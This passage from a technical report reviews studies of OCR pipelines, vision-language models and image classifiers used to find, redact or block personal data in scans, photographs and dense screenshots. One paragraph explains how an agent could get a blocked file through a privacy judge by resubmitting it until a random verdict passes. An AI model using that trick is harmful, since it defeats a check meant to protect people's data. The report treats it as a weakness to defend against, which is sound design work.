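The most careful comparison of OCR and VLMs as readers uses medical images. Scanners and viewing software often print, or "burn", a patient's name and dates into the image, and hospitals must remove them before sharing the images for research. In a second Bayer study, *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models as Engines for Burned-In Protected Health*, Truong, Jimenez Perez and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL 7B on this task in November 2025.

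The experiment compared two setups, both of which used YOLOv11 to find the text and cut it out in small crops. In setup A, EasyOCR read the crops and the VLM classified the resulting text. In setup B, the VLM did both. The comparison therefore isolates the reading stage. Any text that YOLOv11 missed was lost in both setups, and the VLM never had to search the whole image.

The researchers used two datasets. RadPHI-test has 1,000 scans, each with up to eight lines of invented text in random places, fonts, sizes and contrasts. MIDI has 550 scans on which a standard medical viewer displayed up to 40 lines of header data. MIDI's text is more uniform and mostly easier to read, but it repeats dates and identifiers in many places. The protected categories were names, addresses, identifiers, dates, phone numbers and email addresses. A detection counted only if the system flagged the right text and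 linked it to the right position.

The VLMs were clearly better than EasyOCR at reading text. On crops from RadPHI-test, the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text) was 0.03 for GPT-4o, 0.05 for Gemini and Qwen, and 0.29 for EasyOCR. But this advantage hardly showed in the final results.

| Model | Reader | RadPHI-test precision | RadPHI-test recall | MIDI precision | MIDI recall |
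|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | EasyOCR | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EasyOCR | 0.955 | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.988 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini | 0.973 | 0.972 | 0.963 | 0.985 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | EasyOCR | 0.962 | 0.943 | 0.719 | 0.858 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen | 0.964 | 0.953 | 0.751 | 0.843 |

When the three models read the text themselves, recall rose slightly for all of them on RadPHI-test but fell for all of them on MIDI. With GPT-4o as the classifier, switching the reader from EasyOCR to GPT-4o reduced the misses on RadPHI-test from about 19 of 1,550 protected items to about 11, but increased them on MIDI from about 21 of 1,428 to about 33. Having the models read the text also made every pipeline slower.

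One reason is that the word error rate overstates the effect of EasyOCR's mistakes. Its character error rate was only 0.07, which means many of its wrong words had just one or two wrong letters. A language model can usually repair those, as GPT-4o did with "Pationt leutificr", so a cleaner transcript adds little.

A few wrong characters in a labelled name would probably have done no harm, but nothing in a string of digits shows that one of them is wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini had trouble with crops smaller than 12 pixels, where they confused 0 with 3, 6 or 8. This is how 20160730 became 28168730 in the previous section. In MIDI, such dates often appear inside study or series numbers, which the rules did not protect, so the misread date looked like an ordinary series number and the classifier could pass it.

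Failed requests also reduced the VLM readers' recall. Traffic problems, hallucinated output and wrongly formatted answers were more frequent when the request contained images, and the affected text was then missing from the results. An egress judge can avoid these misses if the gateway retries a failed request or holds the file, and never treats an empty answer as a finding that the image is clean.

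Qwen had low precision on MIDI, flagging study numbers as patient numbers and the label "PATIENT NAME" where no name followed. Reading errors contributed little. Its word error rate was as good as Gemini's, so a test of reading alone would have scored the two models about the same.

### Giving the VLM the whole image

The earlier Bayer study, unlike the second, gave a VLM the whole image. In it, Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues compared four arrangements of YOLOv11, EasyOCR and GPT-4o on RadPHI-test, with Presidio as a baseline. They measured how often each system detected that an image contained any patient data and, for some systems, how many of the individual items it found. The image-level result is the closest either study comes to a verdict on an image, although it covers only whether protected data is present and doesn't take into account who will receive the image.

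| Finds text | Reads text | Classifies text | Images missed, of 779 with patient data | Recall on images | Recall on items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | EasyOCR | GPT-4o | 6 | 0.992 | 0.981 |
| EasyOCR | EasyOCR | GPT-4o | 20 | 0.974 | Not measured |
| YOLOv11 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Fewer than 1 | 0.9995 | 0.978 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 77 | 0.902 | Not measured |
| Presidio | Presidio | Presidio | 268 | 0.656 | 0.302 |

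The numbers of missed images are averages over five runs, except for Presidio, whose output is the same every time. GPT-4o missed almost no images when YOLOv11 cut out the text first, and about one in ten when it searched the whole image itself. Its ability to read text and recognize patient data was the same in both cases, so most of the additional misses must have come from searching and handling a full image. Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues report that GPT-4o often left out some of the printed text and sometimes invented text.

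Working alone, GPT-4o also failed to return a usable answer for about 5% of the images. These failures don't seem to explain the misses, because the researchers apparently did not count failures as misses. When GPT-4o read crops from YOLOv11, 1.6% of the images failed, or about 12 of the 779, yet the average number of misses was 0.4.

GPT-4o alone was no use for redaction in this test because it returned no coordinates. Newer VLMs return coordinates and accept larger images, so the 10% miss rate from a 2024 model should not serve as an estimate for current ones. The more durable design lesson is that an operator can give the same VLM crops from a detector as well as the full image, and measure whether the misses fall.

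Presidio flagged 66% of the images with patient data but found only 30% of the individual items, so redacting with it would have left most of the items visible.

The classification stage was easy to adjust. On an early version of MIDI with 200 images, the best-value pipeline (YOLOv11, EasyOCR and GPT-4o) at first treated every identifier as protected, including study numbers. Adding an instruction to exclude identifiers for studies and images reduced false alarms from an average of 72 to 15 and raised precision on individual items from 0.88 to 0.97. However, the pipeline then detected phone numbers in 91% of the images that contained them, down from 97%, although the new instruction did not mention phone numbers. Only 21 images contained phone numbers, so the drop amounts to about one image, but it is a reason to rerun the whole test after any change to the instruction.

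This flexibility comes from the language model and does not require image input. An operator with a working OCR pipeline can replace its patterns with a language model and gain much of the same control, including a rule for ticket numbers such as HD-48213.

### VLMs trained to locate private text

If a general VLM is bad at finding private information in images, another option is to train one for that task. *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes VisShield, a system made by training Kosmos-2.5, a VLM already designed to read documents and locate their text. VisShield receives an image and an instruction that defines private information for that request, for example as names only. It returns boxes around the matching text, or answers that there is no private information. Software then paints over the boxes.

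To train it, the researchers made 20,000 images by printing four to ten invented items, such as names, birth dates and medical record numbers, on ordinary photographs and medical scans. They combined these images with 2,500 instructions written by language models. The correct answer depended on the instruction, so the same picture could require boxes around the names under one instruction and around the phone numbers under another. This taught the model to follow a definition instead of a fixed list, and a sample of 100,000 combinations was enough to do so.

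On names, VisShield reached an F1 score of 0.973 for the text it returned and a mean IoU of 0.913, compared with 0.696 and 0.673 for a pipeline of Tesseract and the language model Llama2-7B. VisShield did almost as well on photographs from collections it had not trained on. Its F1 score was about 0.89 on passport numbers, which were absent from its training, and 0.98 on an unfamiliar format of phone number. Including an example in the instruction helped most with passport numbers, so a helpdesk might benefit from showing the model a sample ticket number along with the rule.

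The choice and set-up of the other tools weaken this comparison. Llama2-7B is a small model from 2023, and the Bayer pipelines with GPT-4o as the classifier did far better than the Llama pipeline here, though on different images. Presidio's IoU was below 0.02 in almost every category, but Chen and colleagues could not tell it which category to look for, so the score probably reflects the set-up as much as the tool. When Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues added their own categories for names and identifiers to Presidio, it found 30% of the items in their test.

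The training images also differ from office screenshots. The printed text was between 3% and 9% of the size of the image. If that refers to height, the smallest text would be about 65 pixels tall in a screenshot 2,160 pixels high, whereas the letters in the helpdesk queue are 12 pixels tall. Nearly all the printed text was private data, so the model had few examples of text it should leave alone, such as product names, menu labels and headings. A test on images with handwriting gave encouraging F1 scores between 0.89 and 0.94, but 20 images are too few to rely on. VisShield shows that training can enable a VLM to draw precise boxes and apply an adjustable definition of private data, but whether this carries over to dense screenshots is an open question.

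### What each design cannot see

An OCR pipeline passes only text on for classification, so it drops the photograph of Keller's helpdesk contact and any signature that the OCR program cannot read. A better OCR program or language model would not recover the face. To catch it, the operator has to add a separate tool, such as a face detector, or hold every image that contains a photograph.

WebRedact, trained on product photographs, would probably miss the face too. Zhao also gave the page generator user avatars, and if these were unmarked in the training data, the detector may have learned to ignore faces.

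A trained detector also does worse on unfamiliar layouts. On completed pages, WebRedact's score for text was 0.623 on new layouts from companies in its training data, 0.552 on receipts when it had trained on none, and 0.471 on Amazon pages when it had trained on none. Its score for product images stayed between 0.855 and 0.875 in all three tests. Product photographs look similar on any site, while the look of a text field depends on borders, fonts and spacing. A helpdesk queue differs more from a shopping page than Amazon's pages differ from those of other shops, so an operator should expect a lower score there until the detector has trained on helpdesk screenshots.

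Extra training data helps only if it resembles the inputs the detector will process. Adding half-completed forms to the completed ones raised WebRedact's average score from 0.771 to 0.797, but adding only empty forms lowered it to 0.758.

A VLM has no comparable blind spot by design, but it omits items unpredictably, as GPT-4o did when it received whole scans. A text detector could help catch these omissions. If the detector marks 40 lines of text in the helpdesk screenshot and the VLM's transcript contains 33, the software can crop the seven missing lines and send them to the VLM again before accepting a verdict.

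## Yes-or-no verdicts on whole images

An operator who only wants to block or hold files doesn't need boxes and can ask a VLM whether the image as a whole exposes anyone's personal data. Researchers have tested such verdicts mostly on photographs, and the open models in the most thorough tests are now old.

### From a question to a decision

The operator writes an instruction, defines what counts as private, and specifies the form of the model's answer. Software then converts the answer into a decision, and it needs a rule for answers that contain no verdict.

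For the helpdesk screenshot, the instruction might ask whether the image shows information about an identifiable customer or employee. It would define that information to include names, contact details, ticket numbers and faces, and to exclude product names and invented test data. Without a definition, the model has to rely on what it learned about the word "private" in training, and it may associate the word more with scenes such as bedrooms than with ticket numbers.

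The wording also determines what "yes" means. Baia, Xompero and Cavallaro (2025) point out in *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* that the earlier benchmark Multi-P2A picks its questions at random from a list. One question asks whether the image does not seem to include private information, so a "yes" means the image is safe. For that question, software that blocked on every "yes" would block the safe images and let the private ones through.

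Searching the answer for a keyword can also give the wrong verdict. One answer in the test by Baia and colleagues was "The image doesn't contain any visible private information", which includes the word "private" but means the opposite. Many model services can restrict the answer to a fixed set of values, which avoids this problem. But if the only permitted values are "yes" and "no", the model has to pick one even when it would otherwise have answered that it couldn't tell. Adding "cannot tell" as a third value preserves those answers, and the gateway can hold the files for a person to review.

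### Three open models on two sets of photographs

Baia and colleagues tested LLaVA, Phi-3.5-Vision and MiniCPM, three open VLMs that had done well on Multi-P2A. None had extra training for the task. The test images came from PrivacyAlert (1,796 images, a quarter of them labelled private) and IPD (6,912 images, a third of them private). IPD combines PicAlert, the first dataset of this kind, with part of VISPR, which labels 67 kinds of private attribute.

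Each model answered two questions about every image. The short one was "Is this image likely to contain private information?", with "Yes" or "No" in square brackets as the permitted answers. The long one reused the instructions given to the people who labelled PrivacyAlert. The model had to imagine it had taken the photographs and was about to post them on a social network, and to answer "Private" or "Public".

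For comparison, the researchers ran S2P, a classifier that its developers trained to relate privacy to scene type. S2P has about 24 million parameters, while LLaVA has 13 billion. The table gives the PrivacyAlert results with the better question for each VLM and counts unclear answers as private. The image counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| System | Private images caught, of 450 | Private images missed | Public images wrongly flagged, of 1,346 | Balanced accuracy |
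|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 402 | 48 | 573 | 73.4% |
| MiniCPM | 303 | 147 | 430 | 67.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 193 | 257 | 125 | 66.8% |
| S2P | 284 | 166 | 166 | 75.4% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of private images flagged and the share of public images passed. LLaVA flagged 89.33% of the private images and passed 57.43% of the public ones, for a balanced accuracy of 73.38%. Its precision was only 41.23%, because it flagged more than half of all the images.

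S2P had higher balanced accuracy than LLaVA but missed more than three times as many private images. Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, which an egress judge usually should not do. But LLaVA's false alarms would be hard to tolerate. If 10 of 1,000 outgoing images were private and the error rates stayed the same, LLaVA would catch about 9 of them and stop about 420 harmless images. S2P would catch about 6 and stop about 120 harmless images, so neither model is good enough to run unattended.

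On IPD, S2P had both higher recall and higher precision than LLaVA. It caught 72.4% of the private images with a precision of 75.8%, against 70.5% and 55.8% for LLaVA. An operator can normally lower a classifier's cut-off to catch more private images, but S2P's results were published for only one cut-off. It is therefore unclear from the published results whether S2P could match LLaVA's recall on PrivacyAlert with fewer false alarms.

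The choice of question mattered as much as the choice of model. With the long question instead of the short one, LLaVA's recall fell from 89.3% to 51.6% on PrivacyAlert and from 70.5% to 10.2% on IPD. Its plain accuracy on PrivacyAlert rose from 65.4% to 81.5%, because most of the images are public and it answered "Public" more often. An operator who compared the two prompts by accuracy alone would pick the long one, which misses nearly half of the private images.

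### Answers that give no decision

LLaVA always answered in the requested form. The other two models often wrote several sentences, or replied that they could not determine the answer from the image. The researchers counted an answer as undecided if it contained both permitted words or neither. They then calculated the results twice, once counting all undecided images as private and once counting them all as public.

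The table shows how this affected recall on PrivacyAlert. The last column, again calculated from the published percentages, gives the share of undecided images that were private. In the whole set, 25% of images are private.

| Model and question | Undecided images | Recall, undecided as private | Recall, undecided as public | Undecided images that were private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision, short | 127 | 42.9% | 25.8% | 61% |
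| Phi-3.5-Vision, long | 28 | 21.8% | 16.0% | 93% |
| MiniCPM, short | 1,580 | 82.4% | 5.1% | 22% |
| MiniCPM, long | 384 | 67.3% | 34.0% | 39% |

With the short question, MiniCPM gave no clear decision on 87.97% of the images. Depending on the rule for scoring those answers, it can look cautious, catching four in five private images, or useless, catching one in twenty. Its balanced accuracy was poor under both rules, at 45.1% and 52.2% respectively, compared with 50% for random guessing.

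When Phi-3.5-Vision was undecided under the short question, the image was more likely than average to be private. Holding its 127 undecided images would stop 77 private images and 50 public ones, a much higher share of private images than in the whole set. MiniCPM's undecided images under the same question were slightly less likely than average to be private. An operator can find out how often a particular model's undecided files are private by checking a sample of them by hand.

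Holding the undecided files also doesn't catch confident mistakes. MiniCPM answered the short question with a clear "no" for 184 PrivacyAlert images, 79 of which were private.

Some of the indecision probably came from the software that sorted the answers. For MiniCPM's answers to the short question, it accepted only a bracketed word. Baia and colleagues print one MiniCPM reply that begins "No, the image is not likely to contain private information". The meaning is clear, but the reply has no brackets, so the software would apparently count it as undecided. The 88% figure therefore depends as much on whether the model followed the format as on how it judged privacy. In a deployed judge, a badly formatted answer would have the same effect as an undecided one, because the gateway can act only on answers it can convert to a yes or no.

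### Blurred, dark and noisy photographs

Baia and colleagues also damaged the PrivacyAlert images to see whether the verdicts would change. They compressed them as JPEGs down to a quality setting of 25 out of 100, made them much darker or brighter, and added random noise or white specks. They left MiniCPM out because its results were weaker.

LLaVA was the steadiest. White specks lowered its balanced accuracy, mainly because it called more public images private. Across all four kinds of damage, most changed verdicts went from public to private, and images it had correctly called private mostly stayed private. For an egress judge, this error is safer than calling private images public.

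Phi-3.5-Vision handled compression and changes in lighting, but noise made it give many more undecided answers, from 127 originally to 601 under the heaviest random noise. The researchers counted those answers as private, so its scores fell less than its ability to classify the images. An operator using the same rule would have more images to review rather than a higher miss rate. S2P also handled compression but did worse on very noisy or very dark images.

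These results probably don't carry over to small text. A photograph of people on a beach is still recognisable after heavy compression, but Maria Keller's name in 12-pixel type may not be readable. The tests also covered only accidental damage, not deliberate changes meant to fool the judge.

### Adding a list of private things to the prompt

In *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a more detailed definition of privacy would make verdicts more reliable, using five open VLMs with between 7 and 11 billion parameters. They first asked each model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the image "violates any privacy policies". They then gave it a taxonomy of private things, such as faces, medical records and licence plates, and asked it to answer "Safe" or "Private".

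The images were 7,977 from VISPR (4,991 private) and 1,579 from PrivacyAlert (381 private). The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for private and safe images, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | VISPR, plain question | VISPR, with taxonomy | PrivacyAlert, plain question | PrivacyAlert, with taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 61.5 | 78.5 | 52.1 | 47.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 75.7 | 39.4 | 67.6 | 34.0 |
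| Qwen2.5-VL | 35.5 | 28.6 | 63.0 | 49.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 40.8 | 38.5 | 71.9 | 30.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 66.0 | 47.7 | 70.6 | 74.4 |

The taxonomy lowered eight of the ten scores and shifted the models' answers in different directions. DeepSeek-VL moved towards "Private" and LLaVA towards "Safe". InstructBLIP changed the most. According to Tsaprazlis and colleagues, it called nearly every image safe when asked the plain question and nearly every image private when given the taxonomy.

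InstructBLIP's VISPR score of 38.5 with the taxonomy fits that description, since a program that always answered "private" would get the same score. Its reported PrivacyAlert score of 71.9 with the plain question doesn't fit, because a program that always answered "safe" would get only about 43. InstructBLIP must have told many private images from safe ones on that dataset.

The list may have caused some of the trouble. It includes pets, home interiors and cigarettes, and a model that applies every entry literally will find something private in most photographs. The permitted answers changed along with the definition, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the list from the effect of asking for "Safe" or "Private". Operators who write their own list should keep it much shorter and test it with and without each addition.

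Adding a caption of the image to the prompt helped only a little with the yes-or-no question. Llama's VISPR score rose from 61.5 to 63.4, and DeepSeek-VL's stayed at about 76. Captions did help the models name the kinds of private content present, a harder task at which all five did badly. On VISPR, Llama's weakest category by precision was "digital identifiers", which covers email addresses, phone numbers, usernames and online conversations. It reported this category for 84% of the images that had it, but only 5% of its reports were right. It found biometric data, which includes faces, in only 2% of the images that had it.

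Verdicts also varied between runs. Tsaprazlis and colleagues took the majority answer from three runs at each of two temperatures (temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's output) and reported the better result. With the taxonomy in the prompt, all three runs agreed at the low temperature but often differed at the high one. This variation means a blocked file may pass when an agent resubmits it. If a judge wrongly passes a given file 30% of the time, the agent has about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting it through within three attempts. The gateway can prevent this by storing the first verdict with the file's fingerprint, but a new screenshot of the same queue would have a different fingerprint.

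### What the photograph labels measure

PrivacyAlert records which photographs people consider private. Its annotators had to imagine posting each picture on a social network and assume that they knew the people in it. They were to label an image private if they would keep it for themselves and a few trusted people, and public if anyone in their network could see it. The keywords associated with the dataset, which give an idea of what this covers, include "messy hair", "forced smile" and "church" as well as "passport" and "credit card".

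Personal data in a work document need not be intimate or embarrassing. The helpdesk screenshot is neither, and a person following the PrivacyAlert instructions might well call it public, but it still exposes Keller to anyone who opens the bug tracker. Similarly, a model can be right, by the PrivacyAlert labels, to pass a group photograph even though every recognisable face in it is personal data.

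VISPR comes closer because its labels record what is visible, such as a full name, an email address or a signature. An image counts as private if it contains any of the 67 attributes. But the attributes also include hair colour, hobbies and landmarks, so most of the private images don't resemble a leaked document. In the test set that Tsaprazlis and colleagues used, only 164 images were categorised as having digital identifiers, compared with 3,864 with biometric data.

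IPD mixes PicAlert and VISPR images, so it combines both ideas of privacy under one pair of labels. Baia and colleagues present their work as a step towards checking documents, and image privacy is a reasonable place to start. But a model could score well on all these datasets by learning that swimwear and family parties are private, which would not help it check a ticket queue. S2P judges by the type of scene, so it would have little information to use in a screenshot.

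### Newer models

The eight open models in the two studies date from between 2023 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current frontier model would perform. A short search of research preprints found no 2026 test of such a model on the same yes-or-no task. The nearest result is for the older GPT-4o, which Baranouskaya and Cavallaro (2026) tested in *PrivLEX* using the PrivacyAlert annotators' question. GPT-4o had 81.3% recall on private images, 51.2% precision and 77.7% balanced accuracy. It scored slightly above S2P but below their own trained classifier, PrivLEX, which reached 83.2% balanced accuracy with higher precision (73.4%) and lower recall (75.5%).

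Two 2026 studies did use newer models, on related tasks. *PriCBMs* (Pei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3 to identify every kind of private content in an image, using a fixed set of labels. The models mostly refused. GPT-5.5 declined for 74% of the VISPR images and 65% of those in a second dataset, FineViP. Kimi K3 declined for 81% and 96%, and Gemini for 92% and 99%.

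On the images it answered, GPT-5.5 had an F1 score of 82.7 on VISPR when all labels were pooled, but only 10.4 when each label counted equally. It therefore did well on a few common labels and very badly on the rest. Pei and colleagues did not establish which sorts of images the models answered, so even the higher score is weak evidence of performance on the full set.

They suggest that the providers' safety mechanisms may be responsible for the refusals. If so, a judge could be too cautious to use, since a gateway that holds every refused file would hold most files. But a model that refuses to label someone's race or sexual orientation, which VISPR includes, may still report a customer's name in a ticket queue. An operator should measure the refusal rate on the actual question before measuring accuracy.

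Some evidence suggests that prompt wording makes a difference. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash label 6,736 VISPR images for 22 private attributes. Their prompt asked whether someone could infer each attribute from the image, without asking the model to infer it, partly to avoid refusals.

They then had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash rate the severity of each image's privacy risk from 0 to 1. Without guidance, the ratings were on average 0.20 and 0.17 too low, respectively. Explaining in general terms that harmless details can combine to identify someone made the ratings slightly worse. Providing the full taxonomy, with four levels of severity, cut the average shortfall to 0.05 for GPT-5.2 and eliminated it for Gemini. A detailed definition seems to help recent large models more than it helped the small ones of 2025, though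 these results overstate Gemini's accuracy because it had also helped produce the labels.

An operator could turn such a rating into a verdict by holding every image that scores above a cut-off. The researchers' second most severe level, which includes full names and medical conditions, begins at 0.514. With the cut-off there, an image that deserved 0.6 but scored 0.4 would pass. The software might not detect the mistake from the written explanation. In one experiment, the researchers told Gemini to assume that all faces were anonymised. Without the taxonomy, it often scored medical scenes near zero, even when its reasoning had mentioned sensitive information.

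Pei and colleagues also ran a yes-or-no comparison, but only between trained classifiers. Their own classifier reached 91.0% balanced accuracy on VISPR. The FineViP results mainly show how accuracy can mislead. In that test set, 96% of the images were private, and an older classifier called PEAK achieved 96% accuracy while recognising just 2% of the public ones, so it would have blocked almost every image if used as a judge.

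### A whole-image classifier in a commercial product

Some companies already sell whole-image verdicts as part of data loss prevention (DLP) software, which searches outgoing traffic for sensitive content. The network security company Cato Networks added this feature in January 2026. This report's only source on it is the vendor's own account, *When Sensitive Data Becomes a Picture* (Waizel, Fershtman and Fried, 2026), which gives no accuracy figures.

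Cato's classifier is based on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a long list of numbers, rather than a written answer. Training brings a picture's embedding close to that of a phrase that describes it.

Software compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If each embedding had just two numbers, an uploaded image at (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.96 to "passport" at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 to "MRI scan" at (1, 0), so the image would count as a likely passport.

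Cato keeps several example images and a short description for each sensitive category, such as medical scans, payment cards, passports and other identity documents, employee badges, and architecture diagrams. The classifier uses only the examples within a fixed distance of the new image, and labels the image sensitive if enough of them belong to the same category. An administrator then sets the rule, such as blocking medical scans sent to ChatGPT. In the vendor's demonstrations, the product also stops an X-ray and an architecture diagram attached to emails.

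This design outputs a number, so undecided answers and refusals aren't a problem. It also catches things that an OCR pipeline can't, such as an X-ray with no text or a passport too blurred to read. But an image that resembles none of the stored examples counts as not sensitive, so anything outside the listed categories, such as the helpdesk screenshot, passes by default.

Adding "screenshot with customer data" as a category might not fix this. Baranouskaya and Cavallaro, whose PrivLEX also relies on CLIP, found that the unmodified model recognises passports and signatures well but can confuse kinds of written personal data, such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and PIN codes. CLIP models also tend to work on small copies of the image. The version that Pei and colleagues used takes 224 by 224 pixels, so 12-pixel letters in a 3,840 by 2,160 screenshot would shrink to about one pixel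 tall. Such a classifier could learn to recognise a ticket queue by its layout, but it could not tell whether the queue contained real customer data or test data.

Waizel and colleagues present the classifier as an addition to Cato's text checks, which seems the right role for it. It can block whole classes of image that nobody should send, whatever text they contain. Files that are risky because of a line of small type still need a tool that can read the text.

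## Misses on dense screenshots and documents

A model that can read small type still has to find the line containing personal data among dozens of harmless ones. How often a miss exposes data depends on how many identifiers the page contains and whether the operator wants to redact or block the file.

### How the number of identifiers changes the odds

Suppose a tool catches each identifier independently with probability r. On a page with n identifiers, the probability that it catches all of them, as redaction requires, is rⁿ. The probability that it catches at least one, which is enough for blocking, is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

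A tool with 99% recall still leaves something exposed on roughly one in five redacted pages that contain 24 identifiers (1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.21). To fully redact 99% of such pages, it could miss only about one identifier in 2,400. Blocking is much easier because the tool needs to detect only one identifier on the page. Even with 50% recall, it would block 99.8% of pages that contain 9 identifiers (1 − 0.5⁹ ≈ 0.998).

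Blocking loses its advantage when the page has only one identifier, because both formulas then reduce to r. The tool with 50% recall would stop half of those pages. A verdict is therefore hard to get right on a page that is almost entirely harmless, such as a ticket queue full of invented test customers in which only Maria Keller's row is real. The harmless text also limits how sensitive the operator can make the tool, because a tool that wrongly flags one harmless string in 200 has a 63% chance of a false alarm on a page with 200 such strings.

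Real errors are not independent. Suppose half of all pages are so blurred that the tool finds nothing on them, and it finds everything on the rest. Its average recall is again 50%, but it blocks 50% of the pages with 9 identifiers instead of 99.8%, and it redacts 50% of them cleanly instead of 0.2%. When errors cluster like this, the formulas overstate how often blocking works and understate how often redaction does.

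### What LeakageBench found

LeakageBench shows that current tools fall far short of the recall that redaction needs. Its 500 pages come from 291 public documents, mainly advertising invoices, emails, letters and forms filed with the US Federal Communications Commission, and scans from an archive of industry documents. Each page contains an average of 23.9 annotated items, of which 8.6 are critical (direct identifiers or linkage keys). The two annotators agreed closely on the 50 pages they both marked (Cohen's kappa of 0.979, where 1 is perfect agreement).

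Vijaya Kumar and colleagues scored nine OCR pipelines and five VLM set-ups in two ways. Localisation F1 scores the boxes regardless of the identifier type the system assigned. Page-level leakage is the share of pages with at least one unprotected identifier, counted here over pages that have a critical identifier. To protect an identifier, a box must have the right type and reach the IoU threshold.

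The table gives the results for seven of the systems. Textract is Amazon's OCR service, Comprehend is its service for finding personal data in text, and GLiNER is a family of small models that label names and other entities.

| System | F1 at IoU 0.75 | F1 at IoU 0.50 | Pages leaking at IoU 0.75 | Pages leaking at IoU 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio with Tesseract | 0.137 | 0.448 | 99.0% | 96.4% |
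| Amazon Comprehend with Textract | 0.304 | 0.589 | 96.8% | 90.1% |
| NVIDIA GLiNER PII with Textract | 0.288 | 0.567 | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.073 | 0.224 | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.044 | 0.242 | 100% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.090 | 0.369 | 99.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with Code Interpreter | 0.249 | 0.614 | 96.8% | 77.5% |

Code Interpreter is an OpenAI tool that lets a model run code, in this case to crop and enlarge parts of the page. It nearly tripled GPT-5.5's F1 at the stricter threshold, but 96.8% of the pages still leaked a direct identifier or linkage key. The pages that leaked had an average of 5.5 unprotected critical identifiers, with a median of 4.

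Wrong labels explain little of the leakage. When Vijaya Kumar and colleagues accepted any sufficiently tight box, even one with the wrong label, the lowest leakage rate among all 14 systems fell only from 96.8% to 94.5%.

The tightness requirement matters more. Suppose Keller's name again fills a box of 100 by 20 pixels. A mask that extends 3 pixels beyond the box on every side has an IoU of 0.73, so at a threshold of 0.75 the name counts as exposed even though it is fully hidden. At 0.50 the margin can be as wide as 7 pixels, and at 0.95 even a 1-pixel margin fails. The near-total leakage that every system shows at 0.95 is therefore weak evidence of what a reader could see.

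The looser threshold has the opposite fault, because a mask that covers half a name can pass. Neither figure measures legible characters. Still, at the 0.50 threshold, the best system left at least one critical identifier without an adequate, correctly labelled box on more than three quarters of the pages. None of these systems is reliable enough to redact dense pages without human review.

### Rereading the errors for a verdict

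A loose box may be good enough for deciding whether to block an image or attachment. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues sorted the unprotected critical identifiers by cause, ignoring type labels. Without Code Interpreter, GPT-5.5 left 3,787 of the 4,315 critical identifiers unprotected at an IoU of 0.75. It had drawn an overlapping box for 96.1% of those, but the box did not fit closely enough. The other 3.9%, about 148, had no overlapping box.

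If an overlapping box means that the model noticed the identifier, GPT-5.5 overlooked about 3.4% of the critical identifiers, even though page-level leakage was 99%. The next table shows results for the other systems under the same assumption, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| System | F1 at IoU 0.75 | Lost to OCR or an invalid answer | No overlapping box |
|---|---|---|---|
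| Presidio with Tesseract | 0.137 | 721 | 735 |
| Amazon Comprehend with Textract | 0.304 | 507 | 575 |
| NVIDIA GLiNER PII with Textract | 0.288 | 569 | 710 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.073 | 1,116 | 823 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.044 | 0 | 670 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.090 | 0 | 148 |
| GPT-5.5 with Code Interpreter | 0.249 | 0 | 23 |

Amazon Comprehend drew the most accurate boxes of any system, with more than three times GPT-5.5's F1, but it left almost four times as many identifiers as GPT-5.5 with no overlapping box. A team that chose a blocking tool by its localisation score could easily pick the wrong one. Part of the reason for Comprehend's misses is that the researchers' setup has no categories for linkage keys, and the benchmark contains 536 of them. Missing categories don't fully explain the problem, since NVIDIA's model had every category available and still left 710 identifiers without an overlapping box.

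The OCR programs lose some identifiers before the search for personal data begins. Of the 4,280 critical identifiers with a usable transcription, Textract failed to recover 14.6% and Tesseract 17.9%. Some of these were near misses, at least 80% similar to the correct text. A language model can often still recognise a slightly garbled name, as the Bayer studies showed, so its verdict might still be correct in those cases. Excluding near misses, Textract lost 8.4% and Tesseract 9.7%. The gap between the two programs is small either way, and changing the OCR program would not help with the larger number of identifiers that the pipelines read correctly but then failed to flag or box properly.

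Qwen3-VL-32B missed 1,116 identifiers because it returned no fully valid answer for the page they were on. A gateway can catch this failure and hold the file.

### Why an overlapping box does not prove that the model noticed

Even a one-pixel overlap counts. One box around the entire ticket queue would overlap Keller's name, her ticket number and every other identifier, without showing that the model had identified any of them. On a crowded page, a box meant for a date can also overlap the name on the line above. GPT-5.5's F1 of 0.369 at the looser threshold suggests that many of its boxes were badly placed, so some of the overlaps may be accidental.

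The error table also counts errors by identifier rather than by page. The 148 overlooked identifiers would hardly affect blocking if they were on pages where the model had boxed several others, but 148 pages would pass if each were the only critical identifier on its page. A model that boxed every string would overlook no identifiers but would be useless as a judge, and LeakageBench has no page-level measure of over-redaction that would show this.

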